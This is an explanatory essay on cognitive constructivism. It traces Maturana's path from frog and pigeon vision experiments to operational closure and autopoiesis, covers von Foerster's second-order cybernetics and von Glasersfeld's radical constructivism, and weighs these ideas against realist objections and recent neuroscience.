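# Cognitive constructivism in Maturana, Varela and von Foerster: knowledge as the activity of a knowing system

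## What does it mean to say that knowledge is constructed?

Cognitive constructivism is a group of theories that treat knowing as an activity, in which a person or an animal builds what it knows out of its own operations in the course of staying alive. The best-known biological version comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) and Francisco Varela (1946–2001). Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), a Viennese physicist who ran a laboratory in Illinois, reached a similar view through cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010) named a closely related philosophy "radical constructivism".

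All four argued against a view of knowledge that most people hold without having chosen it. On this view, the world is there first, already divided into things with properties. The senses gather information about it, the brain assembles the information into a more or less accurate copy, and the animal acts on the copy. Philosophers call such a copy a representation, an inner state that stands for something outside and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Von Glasersfeld (1984), in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, compared this supposed relation between knowledge and reality to matching paint. On the traditional view, knowledge ought to match reality the way new paint used to repair a wall should match the colour of the paint already on it.

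Maturana had once taken this for granted himself. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he recalled the experiments on frog vision that he and the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin had published, with two colleagues, in 1959 and 1960. They had assumed that the frog perceived an independent external reality and used the resulting information to compute a suitable behaviour. Their vocabulary reflected these assumptions, as when they called cells in the retina "feature detectors" and wrote about the detection of prey and enemy. By the late 1960s, after several years of work on colour vision in pigeons, Maturana had dropped both the vocabulary and the assumptions.

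### Four claims

The sentence "knowledge is constructed" can mean two quite different things. In *The Construction of Realism*, Volker Gadenne (2008) distinguished these two meanings, along with two meanings of realism, the position that constructivists usually attack. He numbered the four resulting claims, but descriptive names are easier to remember.

Realism combines an existence claim, that a world exists and has its structure independently of minds, with a knowledge claim, that we can know that world, though fallibly. Constructivism combines a process claim, that cognition is constructive, with a limit claim, that we cannot know an independent world. The limit claim may be inferred from the process claim or added to it.

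Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen and sees a table. According to the existence claim, the table was there before she came in, with whatever shape and composition it has. According to the knowledge claim, she can also find out something about it, such as that it is made of wood, by looking at it, knocking on it and perhaps scratching the underside. She may be wrong, and further tests may show that she is.

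The process claim concerns what happens in a person when she sees a kitchen table. Light from the table reaches her retinas and sets off electrical and chemical events there, which lead to further events in the brain. None of these events looks much like a table. What she has seen before and what she expects to find in a kitchen also influence what she sees. She notices almost none of this processing. The stronger limit claim is that she knows only the table this processing has put together, and has no knowledge of any table as it might be apart from all such processing.

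In a passage that Riegler (2001) quotes in *Towards a Radical Constructivist Understanding of Science*, von Foerster contrasted two accounts of a person who both sees and touches a table. A realist would say that the touch confirms what the person saw, that a table is there. Von Foerster preferred to say that the touch and the sight, in correlation, generate an experience which the person may describe with the words "here is a table". Both accounts include the same sensations in the same order, but they interpret the agreement between touch and sight differently.

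Of the four claims, only the knowledge claim and the limit claim flatly contradict each other. A realist can accept the process claim, and Gadenne thinks realists should, since it rests on results from several sciences and most scientists already accept it. He classes the limit claim as a philosophical hypothesis, which no experiment establishes by itself. Many psychologists and social scientists who call themselves constructivists care only about the process claim. Von Glasersfeld objected that anyone who spoke of constructing knowledge but still expected the constructions to represent an independent reality remained inside the traditional theory. Radical constructivists call that halfway position "trivial" constructivism, and they call their own "radical" because it includes the limit claim.

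Radical constructivists neither assert nor deny that a world exists independently of us, a position Riegler calls agnostic. Realists often suppose that they deny it, and ask whether tables and trees have stopped existing. On Gadenne's account, radical constructivists reject a ready-made world, one in which it is settled which objects there are and which facts hold before anybody has any concepts. Realists are easy to misrepresent too. Almost none of them now think that knowledge requires certainty, and a present-day realist who claims to know that the table is wooden means that the belief has stood up to serious attempts to show it false.

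Three older positions are close to the limit claim. Scepticism is the view that we cannot establish whether our perceptions and beliefs agree with things as they are. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus gave the example of an apple that seems smooth, scented, sweet and yellow but may have none of these properties, or may have others that no human sense picks up. Idealism is the view that reality is mental or depends on minds for its existence. George Berkeley held that to be is to be perceived. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists or can be known to exist. Riegler rejects the first claim, that only one mind exists, but accepts the label "epistemological solipsist" for a constructivist, meaning someone who holds that no mind can get beyond its own experience. Von Glasersfeld admitted some common ground with scepticism and denied that he was an idealist.

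### Santiago and Illinois

Albert Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) describes von Foerster in 1949 as a technician and inventor. He had done physics research during the war, in a programme that the Nazi government directed towards weapons. He submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 but never received the degree, because he could not produce the proof of "Aryan descent" that the university required. In post-war Vienna he earned half his living at a communications company and half as a radio journalist. His small book on memory sold badly but happened to reach Warren McCulloch, the American neurophysiologist who chaired the Macy conferences. Cybernetics took shape at these meetings, where mathematicians and engineers argued with psychiatrists and anthropologists. McCulloch invited von Foerster to speak in 1949, and the group promptly made him editor of its proceedings, partly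 so that he would improve his English.

Von Foerster became a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, where he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958. Most of its funding came from the US Air Force and Navy, which then had large budgets for basic research. The laboratory's staff built perception machines, including the Numarete, which used a network of photocells working in parallel to detect how many objects were in front of it. Von Foerster also brought in visitors from biology, logic and philosophy, including Maturana.

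Maturana returned to Santiago in 1960, after six years of study in England and the United States, to work at the University of Chile's medical school. He taught general biology to medical students and studied vision in birds. His students kept asking what had begun when living things began and had stayed the same in them ever since, and he had no answer. He could list features such as reproduction, growth and heredity, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. In the laboratory, he was struggling with a different question, that of what happens when an animal perceives. For years he treated the two as separate problems.

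Maturana and von Foerster had met at a conference in Europe. Von Foerster visited him in Santiago in the mid-1960s and later invited him to Illinois, where Maturana arrived in September 1968. Von Foerster also got him a place at a symposium on the anthropology of cognition, held in Chicago in March 1969. The organisers wanted a survey of the neurophysiology of cognition, but Maturana decided to leave out circuits, impulses and synapses and ask what must go on in an organism when it knows something. While preparing the talk, he concluded that his two questions had a single answer, because cognition and the operation of a living system were the same thing. The expanded talk became "Biology of Cognition", which the laboratory issued as a report in 1970.

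Müller thinks that contact with the Chileans spurred von Foerster to develop his own position, though he does not derive Maturana's or von Foerster's ideas from the other's. Maturana and von Foerster both spoke at a 1969 conference on cognitive studies and artificial intelligence, and Müller reads each contribution as a direct response to the other.

Varela, a former student of Maturana's, left for Harvard in 1968, took his doctorate there, and returned to Chile in 1970. He suggested to Maturana that if a circular organisation was enough to characterise living systems, it should be possible to state it formally. Maturana answered that they first needed a full description in words, and they began to write one. It was published in Chile as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On machines and living beings") and introduced the term autopoiesis for the continual self-production of a living system. Its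 copyright date is 1972, although some bibliographies, including the one in Whitaker's *Introductory Tutorial* (1996), give 1973. An English version was published in 1980 together with "Biology of Cognition" as *Autopoiesis and Cognition*.

Accounts differ on how closely Varela was tied to the Illinois laboratory. Riegler lists him among its prominent members. According to Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture*, he visited often but never worked or studied there. Von Foerster helped him a good deal, especially after the 1973 military coup drove Varela out of Chile. In 1974, *BioSystems* published the first English-language paper on autopoiesis, with Varela as lead author, after von Foerster arranged it with the editors.

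Maturana's and Varela's views need to be distinguished. Maturana took sole responsibility for the introduction to the 1980 book and referred readers to Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) for Varela's own views. The two had planned an appendix on social and ethical implications but dropped it because they never agreed on its contents. Maturana's *Reflections on My Collaboration with Francisco Varela* (2012) describes several short periods of close work in the 1970s and 1980s, after which the two went separate ways.

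From about 1970 the Mansfield Amendment, a change in US law, limited military research money to projects with a direct military use, and von Foerster had no such projects. He retired in the mid-1970s, his laboratory closed, and he moved to California, where family therapists took up ideas that many of his engineering colleagues had ignored.

Von Glasersfeld reached a similar view by a different route. He started in Italy, in a group around Silvio Ceccato that analysed the meanings of words as mental operations. He moved to the United States in the 1960s, and in the early 1970s he designed Yerkish, an artificial language of pictograms, for a project that tested whether a chimpanzee called Lana could learn a grammar (Glanville and Riegler, *Ninety Years of Constructing*, 2007). In the same decade he was reading the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, and Glanville notes that the phrase "radical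 constructivism" first appeared in a 1974 paper on Piaget. Listing his debts in *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory*, von Glasersfeld put Ceccato and McCulloch first, said that Piaget had held much of the conceptual basis long before, and mentioned Maturana and von Foerster as more recent sources. He claimed viability, the proposal to judge ideas by whether they work within experience, as his own contribution.

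### First-order and second-order cybernetics

Von Foerster's part in this history is hard to understand without a distinction he drew within cybernetics, the field that deals with circular arrangements. In such an arrangement, a sensor affects a motor, and what the motor does affects the sensor, so the system appears to have a goal. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat registers the temperature and switches the boiler on or off, and the boiler changes the temperature that the thermostat registers next.

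An engineer who describes a heating system from outside, and says that its purpose is to keep the room at 20 degrees, is doing first-order cybernetics. Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, called this "the cybernetics of observed systems". Second-order cybernetics, "the cybernetics of observing systems", includes the engineer in what is studied, because she set the figure of 20 degrees and drew the system's boundary around the boiler and thermostat, leaving out the window and the people in the room. Von Foerster cited a parallel distinction by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, in which the first-order observer stipulates the system's purpose and the second-order observer stipulates his own.

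Von Foerster's more provocative example was obscenity. US Supreme Court justices, he said, periodically try to list the properties that make an object obscene. But if Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X but very little about the painting. An investigator who accepts this will study the people who judge paintings and, eventually, investigators too. Likewise, only somebody with a brain can write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory, as he put it in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), has to account for its own writing and its writer.

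The distinction took some years to settle. In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead, a veteran of the Macy meetings, proposed that the American Society for Cybernetics apply cybernetic ideas to its own organisation. Von Foerster edited the volume that included her address and titled the address "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". He reused the title for a course at his laboratory in 1973–74 and for the resulting book. Bernard Scott, in *Second-order cybernetics*, dates the explicit distinction to 1974, and Glanville, in *Second Order Cybernetics*, places the whole development between 1968 and 1975.

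### Other things called constructivism

In psychology and education, "cognitive constructivism" usually means Piaget's theory of child development, which differs from the theory described here. Piaget studied how children acquire concepts such as number and the permanence of objects, and he argued that they build these concepts by acting on things and reorganising what they already know. Maturana and Varela make claims about all living systems, including those without a nervous system, and give childhood no special role.

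The two schools also differ over the limit claim, or at least Piaget's position on it is unclear. Von Glasersfeld adopted Piaget's sentence "Intelligence organizes the world by organizing itself" and read him as a forerunner, but complained that Piaget still seemed to have "a hankering for metaphysical realism". Kauffmann (2013), in *Om realisme og konstruktivisme i Piagets læringsteori og genetiske epistemologi*, argues against von Glasersfeld that Piaget was a realist about the existence of the external world and a constructivist about the development of knowledge. If that is right, Piaget held both the existence claim and the process claim, which are consistent with each other.

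Social constructivism places the construction of knowledge in groups. Its proponents, such as the psychologist Kenneth Gergen, start from the fact that people form beliefs by comparing them with other people's, and they study how groups produce shared categories through talk and institutions. Maturana starts from the single organism. He describes a social system as living systems that interact while each maintains itself, so his account of society has to follow from biology. Von Foerster is harder to place because he held that observers, their language and the society they form all require one another, like the chicken, the egg and the rooster, and that nobody can say which came first.

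The label is disputed even within the school. Karl H. Müller counts von Foerster, Maturana, Varela and von Glasersfeld as the core group of radical constructivism. Proulx (2008), in *Some Differences between Maturana and Varela's Theory of Cognition and Constructivism*, argues that their theory is not a form of constructivism, partly because of its roots in biology and evolution and partly because of its implications for reality and knowledge. The dispute reflects a real difference. Von Glasersfeld wrote mostly about how a thinking person's concepts adapt to experience. Maturana wrote about cells, retinas and organisms, and reached his conclusions about knowledge by trying to explain how pigeons see colour.

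## Why did Maturana conclude that the nervous system does not picture the world?

Maturana's trouble with colour arose when he applied to birds a method he had used on frogs. The frog experiments had already undermined part of the ordinary view of perception, the idea that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of how light falls on the retina (the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye). In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from the optic nerve of frogs to see what travels along it.

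### The frog's optic nerve

The anatomy of the frog's eye already made it doubtful that the optic nerve sends the brain a copy of the image. The retina has about a million receptors but only half a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell receives signals, through intermediate cells, from many thousands of receptors in a patch of retina called its receptive field. Because these fields are large and overlap heavily, the eye's wiring is poorly suited to transmitting a sharp picture.

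Earlier researchers had shone small spots of light on the retina and noted whether a fibre fired when the spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin's group suspected that spots were misleading, because even a spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness. They decided to show the frog things it might eat or run away from, along with geometrical shapes. They fixed an aluminium hemisphere, matte grey on the inside, in front of the frog's eye and used magnets to hold small objects against its inner surface. An experimenter moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside while an electrode picked up the impulses of single nerve fibres.

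The fibres fell into four main classes, each spread evenly over the whole retina. (A thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees of the visual field, which gives an idea of the sizes.)

| Class of fibre | What makes it fire | Width of receptive field | Speed of impulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that moves in and may then stop | About 2° | 20–50 cm per second |
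| Convexity detectors | A small dark object with a curved edge | About 7° in the group's main example | 20–50 cm per second |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m per second |
| Dimming detectors | A sudden loss of light | About 15° | About 10 m per second |

The paper became famous for its convexity detectors. To test one of these fibres, Lettvin and his colleagues moved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye. The fibre did not respond. When they placed a dark, fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, the fibre fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the firing stopped. A dark strip moving edge-first produced no response, but the corner of a dark square did. If the small object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept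 firing until the experimenters switched off the light. Even if the darkness lasted only a tenth of a second, the firing did not resume when the light returned. The group wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The responses hardly changed when the group cut the overall light to a three-hundredth of its former level. So the frog's optic nerve carries the results of four operations on the light reaching the receptors, rather than a more or less accurate copy of that light. These operations suit an animal that leaps at small moving things and can starve when surrounded by motionless food.

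This refutes the copy theory, at least for frogs, but a representation does not have to be a copy. The word "fly" represents flies without looking like them. A fibre that fires when something small and dark moves nearby can represent such a thing, and can also misrepresent it. Lettvin's group wrote of detectors, a description Maturana later gave up. They also wrote that the eye "informs" the brain, that a fibre "measures" how much of some quality the stimulus contains, and that each class of fibres "maps" the retina onto a layer of the brain. In a follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues still asked which qualities of the visual image the retina displays in its output. On its face, the experiment most often cited as the start of Maturana's theory is a study of what a frog's nervous system represents.

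Maturana could fairly reply that "bug" is our word. If a convexity fibre fires at a black disc on a magnet, the firing may misrepresent the disc as a bug or correctly represent a small dark moving thing, and the recordings don't settle which. Philosophers of mind have argued over this frog since the 1980s. One popular evolutionary answer is that the fibre stands for food because firing at small dark things got the frog's ancestors fed. On this account, the frog's ancestry determines what the fibre stands for, so examining the fibre today would not reveal it. This comes partway to Maturana's position, though people who give this answer usually see themselves as defending representation.

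### Colour without wavelengths

Maturana and Samy Frenk began recording from pigeons in 1961. Gabriela Uribe joined them in 1964, and they began studying colour. Like earlier researchers, they found that many ganglion cells have "opponent" preferences, meaning that light from one part of the spectrum excites them and light from another inhibits them. The obvious plan was to match the activity of these cells with the light reaching the eye, as the frog group had matched fibres with edges and shadows.

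The plan did not work. As Maturana recalled in his introduction to Maturana and Varela's 1980 book, many arrangements of light with quite different mixtures of wavelengths look the same colour to an observer. The cells' responses also depended on the geometry of the scene, although the layout of their receptive fields was unrelated to that geometry.

Maturana and Varela later used coloured shadows to demonstrate the difficulty. Two lamps shine on a white wall, one of them through a red filter, and a hand held in the beams casts two shadows. One shadow looks red because only the red lamp lights it. The other looks blue-green, although only the white lamp lights it and an instrument would register ordinary white light there.

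So the group compared activity in the retina with the colours that people report, rather than with the light outside. To do this, they had to describe the activity of ganglion cells without referring to the stimulus, and treat a person's colour report as if it expressed the state of the whole nervous system. They published the result in 1968 as *A Biological Theory of Relativistic Colour Coding in the Primate Retina*, which Maturana later called "a very unknown article". By his account, the scheme generated the entire range of colours that a human observer can distinguish.

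Maturana concluded that the outside world only triggers activity whose form the nervous system itself determines. The same idea appears in *The Tree of Knowledge* (1984), his and Varela's introduction to their theory. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), they wrote that an experience of colour corresponds to a pattern of nervous activity determined by the structure of the nervous system.

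Edwin Land worked on the same puzzle and reached a different conclusion. He showed people a board covered with papers of many colours, lit by three projectors that each used a different band of wavelengths. When he adjusted the projectors so that a green paper sent the eye the same light that a paper of another colour had sent earlier, people still called it green. Land (1977), in *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, proposed that the colour we see is independent of the amount of radiant energy reaching the eye but correlates with the reflectance of objects, the share of each kind of light that a surface sends back. A tomato's reflectance is the same at noon and under a kitchen lamp, so keeping track of reflectance would help an animal that eats ripe fruit.

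If Land is right, the mismatch that impressed Maturana was between colour and the light arriving from a point. Colour matches a property of surfaces much better. A visual system can discount the lighting and recover something about surfaces by comparing different parts of a scene, even though this comparison looks like the nervous system acting independently of the world.

The correlation between perceived colour and surface reflectance is imperfect. The wall behind the blue-green shadow has the same reflectance everywhere, so seeing part of it as blue-green is an error by Land's standard. Surfaces with different reflectances can look identical, and a pigeon, which has more types of colour receptor than a human, will group surfaces differently. Colours are therefore not simply features of the world that any eye would detect. But colour perception can still measure reflectance, even if the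 measurement is rough, occasionally wrong and peculiar to one species. The colour study is good evidence that colour perception is constructive, but much weaker evidence that colours carry no information about objects such as tomatoes.

### Turned eyes

Maturana thought that older experiments could have led to the same conclusion, and mentioned a researcher named Stone, who rotated the eyes of salamanders in the early 1940s. The best-known such experiments are by the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who turned the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees in the same decade. The animals then behaved as though the world were upside down and back to front. They lunged downwards for food held above them, and they never improved.

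Maturana and Varela retold the experiment in *The Tree of Knowledge* with a tadpole. A surgeon cuts round the edge of one eye, leaves the optic nerve intact, turns the eye through 180 degrees and lets the tadpole grow into a frog. With the rotated eye covered, the adult frog hits a worm accurately with its tongue. With the normal eye covered, it shoots its tongue in the opposite direction and keeps doing so. Maturana and Varela inferred that up, down, front and back, as places in an outside world, play no part in how the frog operates, and that the frog has only a correlation between the place on the retina where something happens and the muscles that move the tongue.

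The 1959 paper also reports a related experiment on how the frog's optic nerve regrows. The fibres in the nerve are scrambled, so that two neighbours rarely come from the same region of the retina, yet they end in the brain in good order. Each of the four classes of fibre ends in its own layer, each layer forms a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. Lettvin and colleagues cut one optic nerve in a few frogs, and about three months later the fibres had grown back to their old regions and layers. The regrown map was blurry at first. After 90 days, one point in the brain received signals from a patch of retina about 30 degrees across, compared with the normal 15, but fibres from widely separated parts of the retina did not get mixed up. This confirmed Sperry's proposal that the fibres grow back to fixed addresses.

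A realist can explain these results too. If a place on the retina stands for a direction in space, then rotating the eye 180 degrees should make the frog's aim wrong by exactly 180 degrees, and it does. On this reading the frog has a map, and the surgeon has made it false. Maturana and Varela would reply that calling the map false means comparing where the tongue goes with where the worm is, and that only someone who sees both can do this, which the frog can't. Both views predict the same behaviour in every frog, so the experiment can't decide between them. It does show that the frog doesn't check where its tongue lands and correct its aim.

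Human beings can learn to correct their movements when their vision is inverted. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore inverting lenses, and after about a week he could get around fairly well. That is compatible with Maturana's idea of learning as a change in the correlations between movement and sensation. But while Stratton wore the lenses, his new correlations also worked better than the old ones, because they let him reach for things accurately.

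### A network closed on itself

Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, built his general argument from the single nerve cell. What a cell does at any moment depends on its own condition and on the pattern of impulses reaching it from other cells. If the same pattern arrives again, the cell responds in the same way, whatever caused the pattern. A cell therefore responds to classes of input, and it responds alike to two inputs in the same class even if an observer would call them completely unrelated events. For example, pressing on a closed eye can make a person see a glow, as light would.

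He then applied this to the whole network. Behind the receptors, every part of the nervous system consists of cells acting on cells, and a researcher can pick any point and call whatever arrives there the "input". Each point receives only relative activity, meaning how active some nerve cells are in relation to others, and this activity can produce only more relative activity. This holds even for muscles, which act on the world. When a muscle moves an arm, the eyes, skin and joints change too, and this sets off further nervous activity, so the loop runs out through the environment and back in.

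This property, called operational closure, means that activity in the network leads only to further activity in the same network. In *Cognition*, Maturana (1978) made it part of the definition of a nervous system and counted sensory and muscle cells as members of the network. To show why the environment does not break this closure, he imagined an observer small enough to stand in the gap between two nerve cells. She would see one cell act on her surroundings and the other react to them, and would describe the nervous system as an open network, with an output on one side of her and an input on the other. Maturana thought that an ordinary observer, standing between an animal's muscles and its eyes, makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

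Maturana described the nervous system as closed but open to modulation, so light and sound can still affect it. In his account, an outside event is a perturbation, which triggers a change in the system without determining what the change will be. Closed systems get along in their surroundings because a long history of such triggering has fitted the two together, which he called structural coupling.

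Maturana drew two main conclusions. The first was that a state that begins at the eyes and a state that begins in the brain are the same kind of thing, because everything in the network is relative activity. The nervous system can distinguish them only if something else indicates the origin, such as other events at the same moment, the location of the activity, or the consequences of what the animal does next.

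Maturana also concluded that the organisation of the nervous system produces behaviour, not a representation of the world. He cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. A kitten raised in the dark, and carried by another cat whenever it was in the light, did not learn to guide itself by sight. Light had fallen on its eyes, but its own movements had not produced the changes in what it saw. Maturana took this to show that finding one's way by sight consists in correlations between muscles and senses.

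Maturana also denied that the brain stores representations for later recall. He supposed that every new kind of experience comes with a feeling of uncertainty, which is suppressed once the animal has gone through the experience. The next time, the uncertainty is missing, so the animal takes the situation as known without comparing it to a stored picture. Déjà vu would then occur when the uncertainty fails to appear the first time. This accounts only for a sense of familiarity, and doesn't explain how someone remembers where she parked her car.

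The thought experiment of the shrunken observer is less persuasive than it looks. Little happens between two nerve cells that the cells did not start. But flies take off and branches break in the space between an animal's muscles and its eyes, so its next sensation depends on these events as well as on its own actions. Maturana knew this, and wrote of the independent dynamics of the surroundings, but it means that the environment does more than close the loop.

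The distinction between triggering and specifying also has a problem. Maturana held that a system's structure always determines what an outside event does to it, and that science can deal with no other sort of system. A thermometer's structure, then, determines how far its mercury rises, and a stone warmed by the same air responds differently. Yet the height of the mercury is still a good guide to the temperature. If every object that science can study is structure-determined, the fact that brains are too cannot show that they represent nothing.

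### The pilot and the house builders

Maturana offered two illustrations that have won more support for his view than the technical argument. In one, a pilot lands an aircraft in complete darkness, using only the instruments. His friends congratulate him on a perfect flight and landing, and he is puzzled, because all he did was keep the readings on some dials within certain limits. In the 1978 version he asks them, "What flight? What landing?" On this view, the flight exists for the friends on the ground, and a nervous system is always in the pilot's position.

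A safe instrument landing depends on the dials matching the aircraft's actual position relative to the ground. If someone sets the altimeter for an air pressure ten hectopascals too high, it reads nearly 300 feet too high, and a pilot who keeps every needle exactly where it should be will fly into the ground. He handles the dials as well as he would in a safe landing, so any explanation of the safe landing has to mention how the dials relate to the ground. Maturana's story shows that a pilot can land without thinking about the ground, but it does not show that nothing in the cockpit represents it. Flight instruments are a poor choice for showing that, because they are designed to indicate things like altitude.

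Maturana could reply that engineers design altimeters to show altitude, but nobody designed the nervous system. He accepted that input and output make sense for machines, because a designer has given them a role in some larger system. An observer who talks of the nervous system's "readings" is importing notions from engineering. On his account, a history of living in the same surroundings explains the fit between animal and world, since animals without that fit die. This explains the fit without a designer or a mind to put the meaning in. But the covariation still exists on this account, which only explains how it came about. A frog whose convexity detectors stopped covarying with small moving objects would starve, whether or not anybody was there to describe it.

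In the other illustration, two groups of thirteen workers each build a house. The first group has a leader with a book of plans showing the walls, water pipes, windows and several views of the finished building. The second group has no leader. Its workers start from a line in a field, and each has an identical copy of a different book. This book contains nothing about houses, pipes or windows, only instructions for what to do in a given position and in given relations to the other workers, as these change. Because the workers start from different places, they end up following different instructions. Both groups produce a house, but the second never needs to know that it is building one.

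Biologists said then, as many do now, that the genome and the nervous system contain coded information about the environment. Maturana answered that they code a process, which somebody can decode only by carrying it out, and that nothing in them matches an observer's description of the result. In his view, "information" refers to an observer's uncertainty about a set of alternatives that the observer has defined, not to a substance inside cells.

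The parable holds up well as an account of development. Every cell in the body has more or less the same genome, as every worker has the same book, and cells become liver or skin depending on where they are and what their neighbours do. Frog DNA contains no picture of a frog. But the parable is about whether the instructions contain a picture of the *product*, and biologists who talk of information about the *environment* mean something else. If the second book produced steep roofs wherever it snowed, a reader could learn a lot about the local climate from it, even if it never mentioned houses. Similarly, a zoologist who had only a frog's retina could make a decent guess at the size of its prey.

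The definition of information has a similar gap. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Maturana is right that somebody must first choose the alternatives, but the amount of information then depends on how often the two things occur together. The observer does not determine, for example, whether a fibre fires more often for flies than for waving grass.

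### Reading pictures from the brain

Maturana also wrote that "under no circumstances" can one associate the activity of a particular cell with a particular interaction of the animal, because a cell can reach the same state in many different circumstances. The frog's fibres partly support him, since a convexity detector fires in the same way for a fly and for a bit of black card. But the range of circumstances is limited, and when a convexity detector fires, one can still infer that the frog is probably not looking at a waving meadow.

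Maturana did not say the same about many cells together. He wrote that an interaction makes available to the nervous system a state of relative activity across the sensing elements. Later researchers recovered the most information from this combined activity. For *Identifying Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2008), Kendrick Kay, Jack Gallant and two colleagues had two people look at 1,750 photographs in a brain scanner. From the recordings they worked out how each small region of visual cortex responded to features of a picture. They then showed the same people 120 new photographs and tried to tell from the scans which one the person was looking at. They got it right 92 per cent of the time for one person and 72 per cent for the other, while guessing would have succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Picking one picture out of 120 takes just under seven bits of information,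 and the scans supplied most of it. Since 2023 several groups have used image-generating AI models to reconstruct recognisable versions of what people saw.

None of this refutes the claim about single cells, but it does count against the view that closure means brain activity has no systematic relation to what is in front of the eyes. Maturana would have pointed out that the scientists had both the photographs and the scans, while the brain has no photographs to compare its activity with. Researchers who do this work also note that being able to decode something from the brain does not prove that the brain uses it.

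Testing whether the brain uses the activity of certain cells requires changing that activity. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed tiny currents into clusters of cells that respond most to one direction of motion, the monkeys reported that direction more often. So the activity of those cells helps determine which way the monkey takes the dots to be moving, rather than only correlating with their motion. Part of this result supports Maturana, because the rest of the monkey's brain evidently treated activity from an electrode like activity from the eye, as his argument about inside and outside predicts.

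### Telling imagination from sight

By 1980 Maturana had strengthened that argument. He now wrote that no distinction between perception and hallucination is possible in the operation of the nervous system as a closed network. The 1970 text had still allowed the two to be told apart in the ways mentioned above, by accompanying events, location or consequences. People do usually know whether they are seeing a thing or imagining it, so something must enable them to tell.

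In *Subjective Signal Strength Distinguishes Reality from Imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming studied how people tell real patterns from imagined ones. They asked people to imagine a simple pattern while looking at visual noise, in which a real pattern might faintly appear. They asked each person only once whether the pattern was real, because people who find out that real patterns sometimes appear start to watch for them. Imagined and real signals seemed to add together, and people judged the pattern real when the combined signal crossed a threshold. The brain did not seem to keep track of its intention to imagine and subtract the imagined signal. A vivid enough imagined pattern should therefore pass for a real one.

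*A Neural Basis for Distinguishing Imagination from Reality*, a 2025 brain-scanning study by Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues, looked for the threshold. The 26 participants searched for a faint pattern, present on only half the trials, while imagining either that pattern or a different one. When they vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they more often said it was there, including on trials when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, predicted whether they would call the pattern real, whether or not it was. The anterior insula, further forward, became more active along with it and seems to take part in the yes-or-no decision.

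Much of this fits Maturana's view. Signals from inside and outside mix in the same cells, and no label marks their origin. But his 1980 formulation is too strong, because the brain does distinguish between them. It does so by signal strength, which is not quite any of the three cues he listed in 1970. Strength works as a cue only because things in front of open eyes usually drive the visual system harder than imagination does. When it fails, as it did for some people in the scanner, a person can still use the method Maturana allowed for, which is to do something and see what happens. Someone who stops imagining and looks again will generally find out whether the pattern is there.

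## What is autopoiesis, and how does a system produce itself?

Most living things have no nervous system, so Maturana could not use a theory about closed networks of nerve cells to explain to his students what all living things have in common. In his lectures he tried to distinguish "self-referred" systems from "allo-referred" ones, which make sense only in some context, as a carburettor makes sense only as part of an engine. In 1969 he began to describe living things as systems whose unity comes from the circular way they produce their own components.

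In his 1970 report, Maturana called this the circular organisation. Metabolism, growth and the copying of molecules form a closed loop whose products keep it going. Evolution can change how an organism maintains the loop, but the organism dies if the loop breaks.

The next essay Maturana and Varela wrote expanded about two pages of that report. Neither of them liked the phrase "circular organisation". José Bulnes, a friend of Maturana's, told him about an essay he had written on Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*, action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, making). Maturana put the Greek for "self" in front of *poiesis* to make "autopoiesis". He liked the word because it had no history and so carried no old assumptions.

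### The definition, clause by clause

Maturana and Varela defined an autopoietic "machine" (a word they used partly to rule out any special life force) as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, these components must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes (relations) that produced them". They must also make the machine a concrete unity in the space where they exist, by "specifying the topological domain of its realization as such a network".

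A bacterium illustrates the definition, which starts from a network of processes and so concerns what happens in the cell rather than which ingredients it contains. The bacterium's enzymes turn sugar and salts into amino acids, fats and more enzymes. The first condition holds because these reactions produce the enzymes that drive them. When enzymes wear out, the cell uses other enzymes to replace them, and those also have to be replaced.

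A "topological domain" is a region with an inside and an outside. The bacterium makes the membrane that encloses its region. Enzymes inside the cell build fatty molecules called phospholipids, which become part of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. It also helps to power them, because the cell pumps protons out across the membrane and makes much of its chemical fuel as they flow back in. If something tears the membrane open, the contents leak out, the fuel supply fails, and the cell can't repair the hole. If a drug blocks the enzymes that make phospholipids, the cell can no longer renew its membrane.

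A bacterium takes in food and expels waste. Maturana and Varela drew arrows across the boundary in their diagram of a cell to show that it must be materially open. Only its production is closed, in the sense that the cell's own processes turn whatever they can use into the cell's parts.

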